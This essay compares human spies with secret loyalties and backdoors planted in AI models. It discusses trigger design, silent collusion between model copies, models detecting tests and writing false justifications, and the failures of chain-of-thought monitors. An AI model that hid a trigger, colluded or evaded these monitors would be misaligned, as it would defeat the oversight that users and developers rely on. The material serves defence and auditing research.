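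Human agents who cooperate have to communicate, which can expose them. Philby used Burgess to warn Maclean, and when Burgess and Maclean both fled, suspicion fell on Philby. Copies of a model don't need to exchange anything, since each can reach the same decision from the same weights. Suppose one copy writes a program with a hidden flaw that would help the principal, and another copy reviews it. If the reviewer understands what the flaw is for, it can approve the program without any arrangement between the two, leaving no message for an investigator to find. Only a broadly loyal model could do this, and according to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, it is still an open question whether anyone can build one with current methods.

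The planter also doesn't have to brief the model in detail. Philby's handler had to tell him to get rid of Cowgill, but a language model's training data includes a great deal about any well-known principal, so the model can infer roughly what would help. However, a principal's aims change, and the model's knowledge may be out of date. A planter who wants to send new instructions must give the model some way of recognising him. A defender who discovers that method can use it to impersonate the planter, as the FBI impersonated Rocha's handler.

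Copying also makes a discovery more valuable. After Burgess and Maclean fled in 1951, the British needed almost 12 more years to get a confession from Philby. An auditor who proves a loyalty in one copy has proved it in every copy with the same weights, and the company can withdraw them all on the same day. The proof may not hold for copies that customers have fine-tuned, since further training may have weakened the loyalty in some of them. If the weights are public, people who have downloaded them can keep using the model even after the company withdraws it.

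The damage is also much larger by then. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne imagine Chinese intelligence compromising a leading American coding agent in 2028. The company finds out nine months after release, when the agent has written nearly all the new code at major American firms, and system owners have to treat everything updated in that period as compromised. Ames, by comparison, admitted betraying just over a hundred cases.

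### Running the same model again

An investigator with a saved copy of a model can rerun it from an earlier point with one detail changed and see what it does. Nobody can do this with a person, so investigators can measure a kind of bias in models that nobody could measure in Montes's work.

Suppose a model summarises a report on Cuba and leaves out a paragraph that makes the Cuban army look dangerous. The agency can't infer disloyalty from one omission, because an honest analyst might have cut the same paragraph. But a model's answers vary from run to run, so the agency can repeat the request 1,000 times, then 1,000 times more with another country's name in place of Cuba's. To do this, it must have kept the report, the request and that version of the model. If the model drops the paragraph 300 times for Cuba and 200 times for the other country, chance would almost never produce so large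 a gap. There may still be an innocent reason, such as the paragraph mattering less for one country than for the other, so the agency would have to try several countries. The DIA could not have run this test on Montes, because she would have remembered her earlier attempts.

Saved versions of a model can also show when a loyalty appeared. If a company has kept 1,000 versions from successive stages of training and finds a loyalty in the last, it can test the middle one to learn whether the loyalty appeared before or after that point. About ten such tests, each halving the remaining range, would locate the change, and the company could then check who altered the data or code at that time. This method assumes that the test works on a half-trained model and that the loyalty appeared at one point, but a careful planter might spread the work over months.

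A model may also behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame, describes an OpenAI study of how often six models wrote that they suspected an evaluation. Depending on the model, they did so in 57 to 83.7 per cent of attempts at one test, but in only 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the real sessions OpenAI analysed. If a model with a secret principal could tell the two apart this well, it might behave perfectly in the test. Rerunning recorded work should reduce the problem because the requests are real, though the model may notice if an investigator has swapped the names carelessly.

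### Banerjee's reasons for optimism

Banerjee uses some of these differences to argue that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than accidental misalignment. One of his arguments is that a method of planting a loyalty might come with a way of detecting it. This depends on defenders being able to copy the method and study its traces. His other arguments depend on a particular person having planted the loyalty for a particular principal.

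Banerjee argues for checking one company's model against another's because a single principal is unlikely to get into every leading AI company at once. If the American government suspected one model, it could give the same problem to models from three companies and have them check one another's answers. Misalignment, by contrast, might affect all three, because it is about equally hard for any company to prevent.

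Banerjee sees two ways this could fail. One actor might compromise every company, though he thinks good security, logging and monitoring would make that much harder. Or one company might pull far ahead of the rest, which is the failure he expects. He sees no good remedy for that, since using competition law against a company that is simply better than its rivals would go against the spirit of the law.

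Honest models will disagree about Cuba, just as honest analysts do, so a model that disagrees with the others may be mistaken rather than disloyal. A model that slants one conversation in a hundred will agree with the others on nearly everything, so comparing their answers helps only if the questions include some that it slants.

The short list of likely principals gives auditors somewhere to start. Banerjee includes senior officials of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, officials of the United States and its allies who might misuse a loyal model, and the heads of the AI companies. His larger figures also include technical staff with access to the training systems. Auditors could build realistic situations in which each principal would want a fairly predictable kind of help. But this works only if the principal's name or interests trigger the loyalty. A model triggered by a random password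 gives the same answers whichever name the auditor tries.

Banerjee also argues that defenders need to catch a planter only once. A company that traces a loyalty to one of its researchers can dismiss him, other companies can refuse to hire him, and prosecutors can charge him. The company can then retrain the model with more confidence. Removing a person would not fix accidental misalignment, which the next training run may produce again for the same reasons.

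He accepts that this is less true of foreign states, which can keep hacking and are hard to prosecute. The same seems true of human espionage, since the Russians still had Hanssen after the FBI arrested Ames in 1994. Investigators may also not know whom to punish. If a model favours a company's chief executive, an investigator can't assume that he planted the loyalty, because a rival might have done it to discredit him. A human mole's contacts with a handler help settle such questions, but a model may never contact anyone.

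Banerjee also expects planting a loyalty in an advanced model to be too difficult for one researcher alone, so the attacker would direct an automated AI researcher to do it. The attacker would have to explain the job in something close to ordinary language, and defenders could look for that request in the logs of the company's AI systems. This argument seems right for an employee who uses the company's own systems. It is weaker against an executive who can decide which logs anyone reads, and against an attacker who prepares the poisoned data elsewhere on his own copy of another model.

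Banerjee cautions that "easier" doesn't mean easy. His arguments help only if companies set up the logging, monitoring and security he describes, and he isn't confident that they are doing so. He wants to make planting a loyalty hard enough, and the punishment severe enough, that a rational person wouldn't try. Hanssen claimed that a real chance of detection would have deterred him.

### How many tests it takes to see a trigger

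Triggers make even unlimited questioning unreliable. Suppose a hidden behaviour appears on one test prompt in 10,000. The chance that 30,000 independent tests all miss it is 0.9999 to the power of 30,000, or about 0.05, so they have a 95 per cent chance of showing it at least once. As a rule of thumb, 95 per cent confidence requires three divided by the rate in tests.

| Share of prompts that set off the behaviour | Tests for a 95% chance of seeing it once | Occurrences a day in 10 million conversations |
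|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | About 3 million | 10 |

The right-hand column assumes that real conversations resemble the test prompts. Even if they do, a behaviour can be too rare to show up in testing but common enough to matter once millions of people use the model. A behaviour that occurs on one prompt in 10 million has a 0.3 per cent chance of appearing in 30,000 tests, but would occur about once a day in use. An auditor must also recognise the behaviour. If only one slanted answer in ten is obvious enough to notice, the auditor needs ten times as many tests.

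*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) presents a method for estimating such rare behaviour without seeing it. The researchers measure how likely each test prompt is to produce the behaviour, even if the model doesn't produce it that time. They convert these likelihoods to scores, take the ten highest, and fit a straight line to them, so that the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above *s* is roughly *a* × *s* + *b*. To estimate the score of the worst prompt in a million, they extend the line to the point where only about a millionth of prompts score higher.

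Extrapolating from the highest-scoring prompts should work reasonably well for a loyalty that activates gradually, because prompts close to the principal's interests would produce near misses. A password that either works or doesn't produces no near misses, so the ten highest-scoring ordinary prompts give no information about a prompt containing the password. The researchers also acknowledge that a set of tests may be too small to capture the extremes.

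Guessing a password is hopeless for a different reason. There are 26⁸, or about 209 billion, passwords of eight lower-case letters, so a billion different guesses cover just under half of one per cent of them. An auditor with a large budget could keep guessing, or put hundreds of guesses into each prompt, but the planter can easily add four letters, which multiplies the number of possibilities by about 457,000. The rule of thumb doesn't apply here because the test prompts never contain the password, so the rate among them is zero.

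The planter can also combine triggers. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that a coding agent could misbehave only if the code looks American and also mentions a particular company or government body. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 100 of the developer's test prompts meets the first condition and 1 in 1,000 meets the second, independently. Only 1 prompt in 100,000 then meets both, so the developer needs about 300,000 tests to have a good chance of triggering the behaviour. Inside the government body itself, nearly every prompt might meet both conditions, and an afternoon's testing could expose the behaviour. This is a strong reason for customers to test models on their own work and not rely on the developer's results.

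Planters can also struggle to confine a secret behaviour to its trigger. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger trained a model to declare its love for the politician in response to a sentence about being fed up with a sunset. After about 1,000 training examples, the model also did this on 21 per cent of prompts without the sentence. The rate fell to 1 per cent only after 16,000 examples. If a model misfired on 1 per cent of an auditor's prompts, 300 tests would have a 95 per cent chance of revealing it. A planter with little data or time could easily leave a model misfiring this often.

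A password also has to reach the model. Banerjee and Aarne propose that Chinese intelligence could use its agents inside Western companies and government bodies to insert the password into files that the model will read. The human mole who delivers it has to be recruited and has a handler, and the password stays in the files, where an investigator may find out who put it there.

### What a triggered model could confess

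Human interrogators assume that a guilty suspect is hiding something he knows. Philby knew whom he served throughout his interrogations and could have said so at any time. A model with a fixed trigger and a fixed action may contain no information about whom it serves. The training examples that planted the behaviour needn't include who planted it, why, or that anything is being hidden. If the attacker altered a few neurons directly, as Microsoft's researchers did, there were no training examples.

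The sentence about the sunset shows how little there may be to find. The model's response named the politician, which would have given an auditor who stumbled on it a good clue. But training had taught the model to produce a sentence about love, not to help him, and it would have sincerely given the ordinary answer to "Whom do you serve?" Questioning such a model can fail even if it hides nothing and the auditor does everything right.

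A broader loyalty gives an interrogator more to uncover. Lamerton and Roger place fixed backdoors, narrow loyalties and full loyalties on one spectrum, and the comparison with human moles fits better toward the full-loyalty end.

| Type of hidden behaviour | Closest human comparison | What questioning might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow trigger, fixed action | A booby trap | The act, at most |
| Narrow trigger, free choice of action | A sleeper waiting for a signal | The act and perhaps the principal |
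| Broad activation, fixed action | A bribed clerk who does the same favour whenever he can | The favour, but perhaps not who wanted it |
| Broad activation, free choice of action | A mole | The principal and what the model believes he wants |

In Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, Davidson describes the mole-like type as a model that pursues a hidden goal all the time, using everything it understands about its situation, without needing a password. An auditor can impersonate the principal to such a model, offer it opportunities or look for signs that it is weighing them. Counterintelligence officers use the same methods on people.

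Broad loyalties are also the kind researchers understand least. According to *AI Integrity* (June 2026), current models lack the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for an attacker, though they may soon acquire them. If current models do lack these abilities, most hidden behaviours that someone could plant in 2026 belong in the upper rows of the table, where lessons from espionage apply least.

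### Nothing to follow, but much to record

Investigators caught Ames by comparing his bank deposits with his lunches with a Soviet diplomat, and Montes's travel vouchers helped to confirm that she was the agent they sought. A model has no salary, makes no trips and needn't meet a handler. If its loyalty is already in its weights, it may never contact its principal, and it does nothing outside its work that investigators could watch.

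On the other hand, a model's work is easier to watch than any person's. The company running it can record every request, every answer and every file it opens. The developer can keep the training data and the weights. Banerjee compares the model to a sleeper agent permanently attached to an EEG, a machine that records brain activity, while a team watches for suspicious thoughts. He adds that human agents rely on private notes and unmonitored messages, and that a model's owner can prevent it from keeping such notes or sending such messages to other AI systems. Banerjee thinks these measures give defenders more power over AI models than they have over human sleepers, although he doubts they would contain a model far more intelligent than its monitors.

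Graves concludes that the ability to inspect a model creates a duty to do so. MI6 could not look inside Philby's mind, but an agency that could have examined a model and chose not to would struggle to defend that choice afterwards. How much the agency would learn depends on the evidence in the model's written reasoning and internal activity.

### Reading the chain of thought

A model that reasons in ordinary language may write down an intention before acting on it. Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called this a unique opportunity for AI safety because a monitor can read the chain of thought for signs that the model intends to misbehave. They also warned that monitoring misses some misbehaviour and that the way developers build models could destroy the opportunity.

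A model's written reasoning may not include what influenced its answer. Anthropic tested this in April 2025 by giving two models hints about the answers to test questions, Exame reports. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded the models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints, and the models often wrote false justifications for those answers without mentioning the hints.

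These figures may make written reasoning look less informative than it is. Zaman and Srivastava found in July 2026 that a hint can shape a model's written steps even if the model doesn't mention it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that would fail Anthropic's kind of test passed other measures of honesty.

A model that mentions the real influence only a quarter of the time would still probably reveal its loyalty eventually. If that loyalty affected 20 conversations and each had a separate 25 per cent chance of revealing it, the chance of at least one mention would be 99.7 per cent. Copying helps investigators here, because a mention by one copy is evidence about all of them. But a planter would train the model never to name its principal, and then reading more conversations would hardly help.

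Reading a model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor. In a simulated exercise by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of GPT-6 Astra for violations. According to Exame, it missed 19 per cent of the records containing a violation when it saw only the actions, and 51 per cent when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI didn't say how many records there were or why the monitor did worse. The written reasoning may have given it a plausible excuse for what it saw, much as Ames's colleagues could explain his spending by his wife's supposedly rich family. Both models also came from OpenAI, and AISI warns that related models may share blind spots.

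OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to use only OpenAI's models to process the full reasoning. AISI objected that this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. The restriction also ruled out the check that Banerjee recommends, by another company's model.

Other researchers have found the opposite effect, with written reasoning exposing problems that a monitor missed when it saw only the actions. The difference may depend on how much other evidence the monitor has. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. A slanted summary is such a case, because the action itself breaks no rule.

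The evidence from chains of thought also seems to be getting weaker. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little ability to control what they wrote in their reasoning, which made it harder for them to hide things there. By September, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the newest model's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and auditors needed methods that look beyond the reasoning.

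OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, measured how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they control what they write, two abilities that ought to make monitoring harder. Better text prediction and some design changes improved reasoning without writing, while training by reward and training on text written by other models could increase control over written reasoning. The paper describes both measures as imperfect but predicts that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December, reached a similar conclusion from the institute's own tests of models before release.

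Whether a secret loyalty shows up in a model's written reasoning depends as much on the type of loyalty as on how much reasoning models can do silently. A narrow loyalty with a fixed action requires no reasoning, so there may be nothing to write. A broadly loyal model has to work out whether each situation offers an opening and whether anyone would notice. That is difficult enough that it might have to write some of it down, at least until models can do such reasoning silently.

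### Reading internal activity

A monitor that reads a model's internal activity doesn't depend on the model choosing to write anything. Graves reports that, according to Anthropic's translations of such activity into sentences, two Claude models sometimes suspected they were being tested without mentioning it in writing. A polygraph can show that a suspect reacted to a question, but not what he was thinking.

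However, the translation may be wrong or incomplete, and there is usually no independent record of a model's thoughts to check it against. Graves says it doesn't read the model's mind. An auditor can use the translation as a lead, then rerun the model with the relevant detail changed and see whether its behaviour changes.

Searching for a loyalty is at least a well-defined task. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* suggests asking whether the model gives one person or organisation special influence over its actions compared with similar people or organisations. This is difficult because a model knows far more about some politicians than others, and the extra knowledge may look like special treatment. A narrow loyalty based on a simple association between trigger and response may also leave fainter traces.

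Kwon hopes that a broad loyalty will leave more evidence. A broadly loyal model that decides the time isn't right has still considered its principal's interests, and an auditor might detect this even though the model did nothing. An investigator can't detect such thoughts in a human mole who waits. If the method worked, the most dangerous kind of loyalty would also leave the most evidence. But Kwon calls such methods aspirational, and nobody knows whether they can distinguish a loyal model from one that merely knows a lot about somebody.

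### Are "loyalty" and "sleeper agent" the right words?

Some people object to the word "loyalty" because a language model lacks a person's continuity. It may remember nothing from one conversation to the next, and it has sworn no oath. Graves also argues that models, unlike spies, don't betray anyone for money, ideology, coercion or ego.

The best reply is that the definition doesn't require any of these things. Lamerton and Roger define a narrow loyalty as a model being measurably more likely than the original model to favour the principal, but only under a particular condition. This describes what the model does and leaves open what, if anything, it feels. Continuity lies in the model's weights, which stay the same until somebody changes them, whereas Hanssen stopped spying for years at a time and said guilt was the reason.

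However, the same definition would also cover a model that does one fixed thing for a politician when it sees a password, and calling that model "loyal" suggests a commitment it doesn't have. *Secretly Loyal AIs*, an earlier post by Banerjee, uses a stricter definition. It excludes accidental misalignment, open preferences and models that only drop their safety rules when they read a password. It requires more sophisticated behavior, such as scheming for the attacker or responding to subtle signs of where the model is being used.

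According to *AI Integrity*, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text into public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text let users get past the model's safety rules. Pliny had tampered with the model, but it served no one in particular, and anybody who knew the trick could use it.

"Loyalty" can also describe a desirable trait. *Loyal Agents* (2026) trains models to protect the person they represent when dealing with an opponent who would exploit what they reveal, and calls this loyalty. According to the paper, it requires a model to judge whose interests it represents and who is entitled to which information. A secretly loyal model would need the same ability. An auditor who finds that a model can take someone's side has found a normal skill, and still has to establish whether the model is using it for someone its owner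 doesn't know about.

The term "sleeper agent" has drawn a sharper objection. ITPro quotes Kevin Kirkwood of Exabeam, who says it gives an attack on the software supply chain "a rather cinematic wardrobe". His colleague Gabrielle Hempel adds that security staff learned decades ago not to trust software just because it behaves well in testing. They have a point about fixed triggers. A company that imagines a spy may start interrogating the model, when it would do better to check where the weights came from and who has altered them. The term also implies that somebody sent the agent, whereas Microsoft notes that innocent failures can produce behaviour that looks like a backdoor.

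Banerjee and Aarne stretch the comparison further by likening every kind of model subversion to a sleeper agent, including a constant political bias. A constant bias is never dormant, and they consider it the least worrying kind of subversion because ordinary evaluations can find it fairly easily.

The language of espionage is more useful for a loyalty that requires judgement. Checking where the weights came from doesn't help much if the official model is itself disloyal, and software engineers have no routine procedure for checking whether a program favours a candidate in an election. The vocabulary does some good if it prompts them to check, but it does harm if it persuades people that a model must know a secret it could reveal.
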